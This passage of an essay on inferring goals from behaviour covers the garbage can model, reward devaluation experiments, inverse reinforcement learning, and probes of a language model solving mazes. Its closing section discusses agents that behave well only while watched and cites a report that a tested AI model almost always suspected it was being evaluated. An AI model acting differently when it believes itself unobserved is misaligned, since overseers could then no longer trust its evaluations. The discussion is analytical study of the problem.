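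Solving problems takes *energy*, which stands for the participants' time and effort. Together the participants supply 5.5 units per step. The program represents solutions collectively, with a *solution coefficient* of 0.6. Multiplying the energy by this coefficient leaves 3.3 useful units per step, or 66 over the whole run. A problem needs 1.1 units under a light load, 2.2 under a moderate load and 3.3 under a heavy one. Solving all 20 problems therefore takes 22, 44 or 66 units, so there is in principle always enough useful energy.

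Each step works as follows:

1. New occasions and problems enter.
2. Each problem goes to the open occasion that was closest to a decision at the end of the last step, judging by the energy that the other problems there still needed.
3. Each participant also goes to the occasion that was closest to a decision.
4. The program compares the energy each occasion needs with the energy participants have spent on it. A decision happens at occasion $i$ if

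$$\sum_{\text{problems now at } i} r_j \;\le\; 0.6 \sum_{\text{steps so far}} \;\; \sum_{\text{participants at } i} e_k$$

Here $r_j$ is the energy problem $j$ needs and $e_k$ is the energy participant $k$ supplies. The left side counts only the problems there now, while the right side counts all the energy spent there since the occasion opened. If a problem leaves, the energy participants spent on it therefore still counts towards the decision.

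The *access structure* determines which occasions a problem can go to, and the *decision structure* determines which ones a participant can join. Each can be unsegmented (everything is open to everyone), hierarchical (the most important occasions are open only to the most important problems or people) or specialised (each problem or person has just one occasion). Cohen and colleagues combined these structures with the three loads and three ways of dividing energy between important and unimportant people. This gave 81 kinds of organisation, and they ran each with four orders of arrival, for a total of 324 runs.

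Decisions in the model happen in three ways:

- *Resolution*: participants spend enough energy to solve the problems attached to the occasion.
- *Oversight*: participants decide quickly, while the problems are attached to other occasions.
- *Flight*: problems hold up the decision until they move to another occasion. The decision then goes ahead without solving them. If some problems leave and participants solve the rest, it counts as resolution.

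### Many decisions, few solutions

On average, the simulated organisations made nine of their ten decisions but solved fewer than eight of their 20 problems. Only 40% of the decisions solved any problem. The table shows how this share varied.

| Load | Unsegmented access | Hierarchical access | Specialised access | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 38% | 61% | 65% | 55% |
| Moderate | 4% | 27% | 60% | 30% |
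| Heavy | 35% | 23% | 50% | 36% |

Even under a light load, when participants had three times the energy they needed, 45% of their decisions solved nothing, so a lack of energy doesn't explain these results. Resolution was most common when each problem could go to only one occasion, which makes flight impossible. The jump from 4% to 35% in the unsegmented column is odd and suggests that some of the figures depend on details of the set-up.

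Important decisions were made by flight or oversight more often than unimportant ones. In organisations with a hierarchy, among occasions that arrived early, flight or oversight accounted for 86% of decisions on important occasions and 54% on unimportant ones. An observer who assumed that people take the most care over the most important decisions would have expected the reverse.

Cohen and colleagues also used the model to predict what would happen to American universities as money became scarce. In large, rich universities, the share of decisions that solved problems would fall from 68% to 21%, then recover to 65% as the shortage continued. They acknowledged that this prediction relies on many assumptions about how universities differ. But it shows how an observer could mistake the fall for a sign that the university's leaders had stopped caring about its problems, when only the load, the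 structures and the division of energy had changed in the model.

### A decision that solves nothing

We can follow the rules by hand in a smaller case. Suppose a university department has three members, who each supply one useful unit of energy per step. It has two problems, overcrowded classes and an outdated syllabus, which need five units each. The department also has three decisions to make: how to fill a vacancy, settle the timetable and spend its equipment budget. These decisions open one step apart, and anyone can raise either problem at any of them.

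| Step | Where the problems and members are | Energy needed there | Energy spent there so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vacancy | 10 | 3 | None |
| 2 | Timetable | 10 | 3 | Vacancy filled, by flight |
| 3 | Budget | 10 | 3 | Timetable settled, by flight |
| 4 | Budget | 10 | 6 | None |
| 5 | Budget | 10 | 9 | None |
| 6 | Budget | 10 | 12 | Budget spent, by resolution |

In step 1 the vacancy is the only occasion, so both problems attach to it. When the timetable opens in step 2, each problem moves to the occasion where the other problems leave the smallest gap. At the vacancy, the other problem needs five units and the members have spent three, which leaves a gap of two. No problem is attached to the timetable yet, so its gap is zero. Both problems therefore move there, and the members follow for the same reason. The vacancy now needs no energy and has three units, so the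 department fills it without solving either problem.

The same thing happens to the timetable in step 3. The problems stay with the budget only because no new occasion opens in step 4.

The department could hire a lecturer only because people had stopped bringing up overcrowded classes in discussions of the vacancy. Someone who read in the minutes that the department discussed overcrowding and then hired her would naturally infer that it hired her to relieve the overcrowding. When we find a solution beside a problem, we can't assume that anyone chose the solution to solve it.

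The program supports only part of this lesson. It determines when a decision happens but not what the department decides, because it contains no candidates to choose between. The claim about solutions comes from the verbal theory. The theory also doesn't imply that nobody had a goal. One member may have wanted to hire this lecturer for years and waited for a vacancy. Her goal could then explain the appointment, even though the goal of relieving the overcrowding didn't guide it.

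### Does the program match the theory?

Strangely, nobody in the example was considering the vacancy when the department filled it. In *Recycling the Garbage Can*, Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001) reran the original program and found that its agents moved in lockstep. They concluded that the simulation and the verbal theory were incompatible.

Fioretti and Lomi (2008) explain the criticism in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*. The theory describes streams that meet largely by chance, but in the program all the problems and participants move towards the occasion closest to a decision, so they tend to end up at the same one. When problems leave, they all leave together, so the decision made after they have gone can't solve any of them. If the participants leave in the same step, the decision happens without them too. Inamizu (2006), in *Re-examination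 of “garbage can model” using multi agent simulator*, also found that decision-makers, and sometimes problems, moved together when the structure was unsegmented.

Johan Olsen, one of the model's creators, replied that this design was deliberate and was meant to convey that people in organisations often meet the same problems repeatedly without solving them. Fioretti and Lomi object that this was supposed to be one of the model's findings, and a program can't provide evidence for what its designers built into it. This objection seems right, but it doesn't affect every result. If the department's members had stayed with the vacancy in step 2, they would still have filled it without solving anything.

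For *Garbage Can Code* (2015), Inamizu converted the original Fortran program into a modern language and ran it again. This showed that the program doesn't detect the three styles of decision (resolution, oversight and flight). None of the ten statistics it prints covers them, so Cohen and colleagues may have counted them from the step-by-step histories that it can also print. The rerun confirmed that some decisions happened with no decision-maker present. It also showed that the program treats each new occasion as if it already had a problem attached, perhaps to prevent such decisions.

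Fioretti and Lomi built a new version closer to the verbal theory. Participants, problems, solutions and occasions move separately and at random around a grid. If a participant, a solution and an occasion land on the same square, the result is a decision by oversight. When a problem is there too, the participants solve it if their ability multiplied by the quality of the solution is great enough. Otherwise they are stuck until an occasion carries the problem away.

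This version confirmed five of the original findings. Most decisions were made by oversight, harder problems made the organisation less efficient, many problems stayed unsolved for a long time, and important occasions were the least likely to solve problems. Participants also kept meeting the same problems, although nothing forced them to move together. About 63% of their encounters with problems were repeats, compared with 13% for occasions and 16% for solutions. Three other findings did not hold, including the finding that organisations solve important problems first.

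The result about oversight is less impressive than it sounds because, as Fioretti and Lomi explain, three things moving at random are more likely to land on the same square than four. Real people who want to solve a problem can put it on the agenda.

### What happened when people played

In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012) replaced the simulated participants with people. Sixteen groups of four played ten rounds of a smaller version of the simulation, with eight occasions and 16 problems. A screen showed each player how much effort every open occasion still needed, and each player chose one to work on. The more problems a group solved, the more its members could expect to earn.

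The table compares the groups with two simulations, one using the original rule and one in which participants chose at random.

| | People | Original rule | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 16 | 2.98 | 2.64 | 6.04 |
| Decisions made, out of 8 | 6.31 | 5.82 | 6.78 |
| Decisions by flight or oversight | 62% | 60% | 42% |

The groups did about as badly as the original model, and much worse than they would have by choosing at random. Their choices fitted the model's rule only 57% of the time. Another 34% of the time, they chose the occasion that needed the most effort. The 57% is modest support for the rule, since a player with only two occasions open would follow it half the time by chance.

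Groups didn't improve over the ten rounds. Players said in interviews afterwards that they had confused each other by trying to adapt. Further simulations suggested that a group solves more problems when more of its members take on the hard occasions.

The players in this experiment shared the goal of solving problems, had no conflicting interests and earned more if they succeeded, yet most of their decisions solved nothing. An observer who saw only the decisions might conclude that the players wanted to finish tasks quickly and didn't care about the problems. So decisions made by flight or oversight don't show that a group lacks a goal. The experiment also doesn't test the first part of the theory, that an organised anarchy has unclear preferences, because the players' preferences were clear.

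### Problems in a queue

Glynn, Greve and Rao, in *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making*, keep the idea that problems arrive unpredictably but replace the rule about where they go with a queue, in which the next free person takes the first problem in line. In the simplest version, people eventually solve every problem if they can work faster than problems arrive.

Suppose one clerk receives an average of nine complaints a day and can deal with ten. If arrivals and working times vary as the model assumes, a complaint takes a full working day on average, mostly spent waiting. Suppose the office then allows only one complaint to wait and drops any that arrive when that place is taken. The formulas imply that the office drops about 30% of complaints and deals with the rest in an average of 0.15 days, so it looks much faster even though it solves fewer problems.

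Glynn and colleagues describe a telephone operator who cuts off a difficult caller, seemingly by accident, to get through more easy calls. An operator whose pay depends on the number of calls has a good reason to do this. A problem may therefore go unsolved because one person is pursuing a goal very effectively, though not the goal the caller would attribute to the company.

### Goals that form after the action

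James March, another of the model's creators, questioned whether goals have to come before decisions. A summary of his *The Technology of Foolishness* lists the assumption that they do among three articles of faith in our society. According to this assumption, we start with goals, choose based on them, and can explain our actions only by referring to them.

March (1978), in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, points out that a rational choice requires guessing both what will happen and what we will want when it does. Theories of bounded rationality had mostly dealt with guesses about what will happen. Guesses about what we will want are harder for an observer to allow for, because our choices can affect what we come to want.

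Suppose a department hires a statistician because she is the only good candidate that year. Her courses fill up, her colleagues enjoy working with her, and five years later the department makes data analysis its main priority and hires four more people like her. That goal explains the four later appointments, but it didn't exist when the department made the first, even though a historian might see the first as the start of a plan. Cohen and colleagues said that organised anarchies discover their preferences by acting more than they act on preferences they already have.

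Trying things out can itself be a way of pursuing a goal. The department may have been looking for a subject worth specialising in, and one sign of this would be that it tried several subjects and dropped the disappointing ones. Even then, it would be wrong to say that the department wanted to specialise in data analysis from the start.

An observer can guard against this mistake by considering the early behaviour separately. The first appointment alone would hardly favour a plan to specialise over the simpler explanation that she was the best candidate. Baker and colleagues' models help because they allow an agent's goal to change, but the observer must also allow for a period before the goal existed.

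An organisation's own account may not show why it made a decision. Starbuck (1983) argues in *Organizations as Action Generators* that organisations mostly act without reflection, then create problems and opportunities to justify what they have done. This is a sweeping claim, but if it is even sometimes true, a reason first recorded after a decision is weak evidence of why people made it.

### Which organisations does the model fit?

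Cohen and colleagues thought the model described part of what almost any organisation does, but not all of it. They expected it to fit public, educational and illegitimate organisations best. It would poorly describe how the department store in the previous section set its prices, because the store had a fixed rule for that. The same store might still choose a new head office in something like the way the model describes.

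Some evidence comes from real organisations. Glynn and colleagues describe a study of open-source software in which many programmers drifted between bugs. Fewer programmers went to hard bugs, and more went to bugs that had already attracted many. Takahashi (2023), in *On the “yarisugoshi” phenomenon*, recounts asking Japanese businesspeople about situations in which decisions by flight occur. They at first denied that such situations existed, but a questionnaire survey confirmed that they did. These studies suggest that parts of the process are real, but neither they nor the 40% figure from the original simulation shows what share of a real organisation's decisions the process explains.

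Preferences may still matter when individual decisions look accidental. Bendor and Shotts (2012), in *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory*, built three models in which behaviour could be chaotic in the short run, but the overall pattern of choices still depended on how far people's preferences conflicted, what they paid attention to and how often they made errors. In one model, timing also created order, but only when preferences did too. An observer may therefore learn about people's goals from many decisions even if no single decision reveals them.

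A disorderly process can also serve a goal well. *Adaptive Rationality, Garbage Cans, and the Policy Process* (Ganz, 2021) compares legislatures in which different members take part in different decisions with a benevolent dictator who controls everything. When the effects of policies are very hard to predict, a legislature whose members disagree only moderately can get better results than the dictator, because it both tries new policies and improves existing ones. Someone who wanted good laws might therefore set up such a legislature, even though few of its individual decisions would look like the best way to get them.

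Therefore, when an organisation's aims are vague, its methods are uncertain and its participants keep changing, the model gives us good reason not to assume that a decision was the best means to its stated goal. It gives us much less reason to reject that assumption when the same people work towards a clear target by methods they understand. Even then, the laboratory groups showed that people who share a goal may coordinate so badly that their decisions hide it.

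## What can experiments reveal that watching cannot?

The researchers who ran the laboratory groups knew what the players wanted, because they had chosen what to pay them for. Most observers don't know what an agent wants, and watching for longer doesn't always help, since the situations in which two goals would lead to different behaviour may never come up. An experimenter can create those situations. Suppose a walker goes to café B every morning, and we don't know whether she goes for the espresso or the company. We could give her an espresso machine. If she then stops going, she probably went for the espresso. If she keeps going, it may be for the company or out of habit.

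### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists use a harsher version of this test on rats. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them another kind whether they pressed or not. They then made some of the rats averse to the food they had worked for, and the others averse to the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

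This procedure is called *outcome devaluation*, and its details rule out several simpler explanations. Every rat had developed an aversion to one of the foods, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The absence of food during the test also matters. If pressing the lever had still produced food, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now had a nasty result, and even a rat that pressed from habit would have slowed down. To press less without that experience, a rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing leads to this food and that this food is no longer worth having.

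A rat that presses less after the illness was therefore probably pressing to get the food. If it presses as much as before, researchers usually conclude that it is acting out of habit, with the sight of the lever triggering the pressing whatever the food is now worth. Adams found that rats kept pressing as much after longer training (see the first section). Both conclusions assume that rats work for food they like, since a rat that sought out what it disliked would press more after the illness.

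Pressing may become a habit because the animal no longer experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets, as Dickinson argued, rather than because of the amount of training. A rat that has settled into steady pressing gets food steadily, and no longer finds out what happens when it stops. Habits can also develop after little training if pressing faster brings hardly any more food. Two rats may therefore press equally often, one for the food and one from habit, and we couldn't tell which was which by watching them.

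Behaviour can also be inflexible and still serve a goal. In *Habits as action sequences*, Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014) describe goal-directed choices that an agent carries out as ready-made sequences, without reconsidering every step. For example, the walker may decide she wants an espresso, then follow her usual route to B so automatically that she walks past a notice that B is shut.

### Looking for habits in people

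Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that longer training had the same effect on people as on rats. Their participants pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they wanted no more. Those trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those trained for one day. But in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues reported five experiments, all of which failed to produce habits through longer training.

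In three of these, people pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks or a loud noise, or pressed keys to collect coins worth points. The researchers then unplugged one electrode, took out an earpiece or announced that certain coins would now lose points. The other two experiments closely followed the one with snacks. The table shows the change in people's presses per second between the end of training and the test.

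| Experiment | Training | Snack they still wanted | Snack they were full of |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 day | +0.42 | −0.24 |
| First | 3 days | +0.44 | −0.40 |
| Second | 1 day | +0.31 | −1.10 |
| Second | 3 days | −0.26 | −1.65 |

The people who trained for three days had pressed about five times as often during training, but they distinguished between the snacks just as well. In each experiment, the data were nearly four times as probable if the length of training made no difference to this as if it did. But in the second experiment, the three-day group agreed more strongly that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to. Their pressing may have felt more automatic without becoming less sensitive to what they wanted.

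Three days may be too short. A diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite found that people took an average of 66 days to form an everyday habit. The laboratory tasks were also easy, which left people plenty of attention to think about what they wanted, whereas Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner.

*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports more success with a phone game, in which longer training did make people less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who got more training and more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. Another standard test changes an action that used to earn a reward so that it prevents the reward, and checks whether people stop. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that this test failed to detect habit induction in humans (*The degraded contingency test fails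 to detect habit induction in humans*).

Someone who does keep responding may have a strong habit, or she may have an ordinary habit and be bad at overriding it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, often keep responding after devaluation, which some researchers attributed to unusually strong habits. De Wit and colleagues think weak goal-directed control is a better explanation. In one study, the patients' errors were related to how well they knew which action led to which reward, but not to how well they knew which action went with which cue. Such a patient may want the right outcome but have trouble acting on that desire.

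Changing the setting can provide further evidence. In a field experiment, people who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more there than others did, even when the popcorn was stale. In a meeting room, the strength of their habit didn't predict how much stale popcorn they ate. This suggests that the cinema was prompting them to eat, since the popcorn was no better there.

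### Choosing the environments

Devaluation changes what an outcome is worth to the agent. An experimenter can instead change which actions lead to which outcomes. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) asked how much of an agent's reward function an observer could learn this way.

Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, never changes what the agent does, so Amin and Singh fix the scale by setting the worst state's reward to 0 and the best state's to 1. The remaining ambiguity comes from the choice of environment, since two reward functions may lead to the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another.

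Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may want nothing else, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y. We can move the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y is 4. If the agent now goes to y and stays there, y must be worth something to it. With a discount factor of 0.8, and ignoring anything the agent passes on the way, y must be worth at least $0.8^7$, or about 21%, of what x is worth.

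If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, the whole reward function can be measured in three stages:

1. Put the states in pairs and let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. It will choose the better one. Pair up the winners and repeat until only the best state is left.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there for ever and taking a gamble, which leads permanently to either the best state or the worst. If the agent stays, make the gamble more attractive next time. If it gambles, make it less attractive. The chance of the best state at which the agent is indifferent is the reward of the state it is in.

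For example, suppose our walker likes home least and café B most. While in café A, she is offered different chances of going to B, and she goes home if she accepts and loses. She turns down a 50% chance, accepts a 75% chance and turns down a 62.5% chance. If home is worth 0 to her and B is worth 1, A is worth between 0.625 and 0.75.

The experimenter can test all the states at once, because each experiment shows what the agent would do in every state. With 16 states, four experiments are enough to find the best state and four to find the worst. Six more give the value of every other state to within 1/128. Doubling the number of states adds only two experiments.

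This result relies on strong assumptions. The agent's reward must depend only on its current state and stay the same across experiments. The agent must also know how each new environment works and always act optimally in it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no set of environments is enough if we don't know how the agent decides. An agent that values all states equally is also an exception, because it may do anything.

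A real experimenter can't freely choose where every action leads, so Amin and Singh also considered one who can only build walls. They simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. They tried many ways of inferring the rewards from a single maze, and even the best had an error of more than 5 for at least one square. Their own method uses several mazes, choosing each one to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as it can, even if the agent responds in the least informative way. They prove that this takes only slightly more mazes than the best possible plan.

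### When the agent has to guess

An agent in an unfamiliar environment often has to guess what its actions will lead to, and an observer may not know what it will guess. Bellot and colleagues calculated how much this limits the observer's ability to predict the agent's behaviour, even when the observer knows the agent's goal and the agent always chooses what it believes is best.

An agent is *grounded* in an environment if it is right about what each of its decisions leads to there. In a new situation, a grounded agent is *weakly predictable* if an observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

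For example, the medical AI from the first section has to choose between two treatments, P and Q. Among its usual patients, 40% recover with P and 60% with Q, so it prescribes Q. Now it has to treat people who also take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to a particular level. Of the usual patients, 40% already have that level without the drug. Of that 40%, half recover with P and all recover with Q.

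For people who would have had that blood pressure anyway, the drug changes nothing. They make up 40% of patients, so they contribute 20 percentage points to the recovery rate with P and 40 with Q. But the AI has never seen what happens to the other 60% at this blood pressure. For all we know, it believes that either treatment would cure all of them or none of them.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate among usual patients | 40% | 60% |
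| Lowest rate the AI might expect with the drug | 20% | 40% |
| Highest rate the AI might expect with the drug | 80% | 100% |

If the AI holds the beliefs least favourable to Q, it expects 40% of patients to recover with Q and 80% with P, so Q's advantage is −0.4. Under the beliefs least favourable to P, it expects 20% to recover with P and 100% with Q, so P's advantage is −0.8. Either treatment might look worse to the AI, so we can't rule out either.

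The paper's main theorem extends this comparison to any such choice. We can rule out a decision if some other decision would look better to the agent under every set of beliefs that fits what we have seen. The theorem also shows that if no decision can be ruled out this way, there are always two models of the world that fit everything observed and favour different choices.

Prediction is easier when the new situation was common in the old environment. Suppose 80% of the usual patients had the right blood pressure, and the same proportions of them recovered. The AI would then expect at least 80% of patients to recover with Q and at most 60% with P, so we could rule out P. In this example, we can do so whenever more than two-thirds of the usual patients had the right blood pressure.

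The bounds also depend on what else we assume about the AI:

| Assumption | Q's advantage in the worst case | P's advantage in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Its beliefs about its usual patients are exactly right | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Those beliefs may be slightly wrong (a total variation distance of up to 0.1) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues its own measure of health, which is positive in at least 90% of cases where the official one is | −0.64 | −0.82 |
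| It knows that something about blood pressure has changed, but we don't know what it thinks has changed | −1 | −1 |

The same problem affects inferences about goals. If the AI gave the new patients P, an observer who was sure that Q was better for them might conclude that the AI no longer cared about recovery, when it might only have a different idea of how the disease works. An experimenter could reduce this risk by letting the AI learn what happens to some patients who take the second drug. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds become tighter when an agent is grounded in several environments.

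### Rotated mazes and a useless key

We don't know exactly what a language model believes or how it decides. Arghal and colleagues tested one, GPT-OSS-20B, by asking it to move through a maze to a goal square in as few steps as possible. The model could see the whole maze and chose one step at a time.

The researchers then reflected and rotated the mazes, swapped the start with the goal, and exchanged rows with columns. None of these changes affects the length of the shortest route. Across 300 pairs of mazes, they found no significant change in how often the model reached the goal or how accurately it moved. We would expect this if the model responded to the goal and the walls rather than to incidental features of the layout.

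The evidence is weaker if the original mazes placed starts and goals at random. A model biased towards moving right would then do better in the original maze about as often as in its mirror image. The researchers looked for a consistent rise or fall in performance across all the pairs of mazes, so their test could miss such a bias.

Adding the useless key from the first section was a more revealing change. The model picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the model's inefficient moves, 75% were towards the key, but about half of random moves on an open grid would be too.

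Another maze had two equally short routes, one of which passed through a useless key. The model picked up the key 67% of the time, whereas an agent with no preference between the routes would do so about 50% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same maze without the key. The key therefore seems to have attracted the model a little. Arghal and colleagues suggest this may be because keys usually mean progress in games. We couldn't have discovered this attraction from mazes where the key opened a door, because fetching the key was the right thing to do there.

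### Reading the model's map and plan

An agent may make a wrong move because it has a mistaken picture of its surroundings, even if the move would be good were that picture accurate. To test whether this explained the model's mistakes, Arghal and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small neural network, to predict from the model's internal activity what it represented in each square of the maze. The probe got about 70% of the squares right, and placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average.

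Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% were right on the map that the probe recovered. The researchers conclude that many of the mistakes came from an imprecise map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the probe's map may differ from the one the model used. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze better than they fitted the recovered map, and most of the moves that looked wrong on the recovered map were right in the real maze. Some of the 58% may also be coincidence, since an inaccurate map will sometimes make a wrong move look right.

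Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once from its activity. It got the first move right 42% of the time before the model had reasoned about the maze and 66% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Routes often continue in the same direction, so guesses that took this into account would do better than 0.1%, but the model's activity does seem to contain some information about later moves.

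This still doesn't prove that the model has a goal. The pins on a music box's cylinder also record every note it is about to play, but a music box has no goal. To test whether the model's plan served a goal, we would change the model's representation of where the goal is and see whether the plan changed to match.

Arghal and colleagues copied a model's activity from a maze with the goal or starting point moved into its run in the original maze. Copying the activity of a single layer of the network never changed the model's next move in 456 attempts, while copying all the layers at once always changed it. But copying all the layers transfers nearly everything relevant from the other run, so it doesn't show which part of the activity the model uses to choose its moves.

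Even if we found that part, we wouldn't know why the model was heading for the goal square. It might be trying to reach the square, finish the task or produce an answer like those that earned a reward in training. To tell these goals apart, we would need situations where they led to different moves.

### How long a choice takes

An experimenter can also measure how long a choice takes. People usually decide faster when they clearly prefer one option, so response times can show how strong a preference is. Like the recorded searches in the arithmetic experiment, response times also provide some evidence of how a person reached her choice.

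Psychologists often describe this with the *drift-diffusion model*. The chooser collects noisy impressions in favour of each option until the balance reaches a threshold on one side or the other. Let $v$ be how fast the balance tends to move towards the better option, which depends on how much better that option is. Let $b$ be the threshold, which is higher for a more careful chooser. If we measure both in units that set the noise to 1, then

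$$P(\text{better option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2vb}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(vb)$$

The first formula is Boltzmann choice again. It contains only the product of $v$ and $b$, so a strong preference with little care can lead to the same choices as a weak preference with more care. The second formula lets us tell them apart:

| Chooser | $v$ | $b$ | Picks the better option | Average time |
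|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger preference, less care | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.9 seconds |
| Weaker preference, more care | 0.25 | 2 | 73% | 3.7 seconds |

The time a walker takes to decide might show whether she barely cares where she goes or cares a great deal but chooses carelessly. Her visits to B don't show this, as discussed in an earlier section.

Response times can suggest how someone would rank two options she has never compared. If she chooses A over C in one second, and B over C in three, her preference for A over C is probably stronger than her preference for B over C. We would then expect her to choose A over B.

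Inferring the strength of a preference from response times assumes that the only important difference between the choices is how much better one option is. A choice may also be slow because the menu is hard to read, or fast because it is a habit. A satisficer may choose quickly because the first option she sees is good enough, even if another would be much better. The safest approach is therefore to compare the same person's response times across similar choices, and to change the order of the options. Comparisons between people are riskier because one person may be quicker at telling options apart.

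### Agents that know someone is watching

In all these experiments, the observer hopes that the agent will behave as it would have anyway. A rat pressing a lever probably doesn't wonder what the experimenter wants, but people do, and this may have affected even the snack experiments. De Wit and colleagues reminded participants every day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want more of a snack, while Tricomi's participants heard this only on the first day. The daily reminder may have helped the three-day groups to stop.

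An agent that knows about the observer can make its goal easier to infer if it wants to help. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes earlier work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a person and a machine act in the same environment and the person can deliberately show the machine what she wants through her actions. That work used only one task, so several reward functions could still fit her behaviour. The 2017 paper suggests combining this approach with many tasks.

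An agent may also want to mislead the observer. Suppose a firm uses Amin and Singh's gambles to measure how much a driver dislikes the night shift, so that it can decide how much extra to pay her. On a scale where the worst shift is worth 0 to her and the best is worth 1, the night shift is worth 0.6. The firm lets her choose between the night shift and a gamble with equal chances of the best shift and the worst. The gamble is worth only 0.5 to her, so she should refuse it. But if she knows how the firm will use her answer, she may accept the gamble to exaggerate her dislike of the night shift. She loses 0.1 on average but may gain much more than that in extra pay. The method would then give the wrong answer, because it works only if she cares about nothing beyond the outcome of the experiment itself.

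Sometimes an agent only has to behave well until the observer leaves. Suppose a manager wants to know whether a shop assistant is conscientious or just wants to look it. An assistant who just wants to look conscientious gains 1 from an hour of idleness if nobody is watching and loses 9 if the manager sees him, so he will work whenever he thinks the chance that she is watching is above 10%. A conscientious assistant will work too, so watching a thousand hours of good work wouldn't help the manager tell them apart.

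The manager could watch her assistant in secret, but this works only while he thinks it unlikely. If he finds out about her hidden camera, he will work all the time, and she will no longer learn what he would do if he were sure he was alone. The same problem arises with AI models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that one model it tested almost always considered that it might be in an evaluation.

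The manager can learn more by increasing what the assistant could gain by stealing. She could leave a wallet containing £20 where he will find it, and later one containing £2,000. An honest assistant would hand in both, while one who only wanted to seem honest might hand in the first and keep the second. If he hands in both, she has better evidence that he is honest, though he may have guessed that the second wallet was a test, or be waiting for a chance to steal more.
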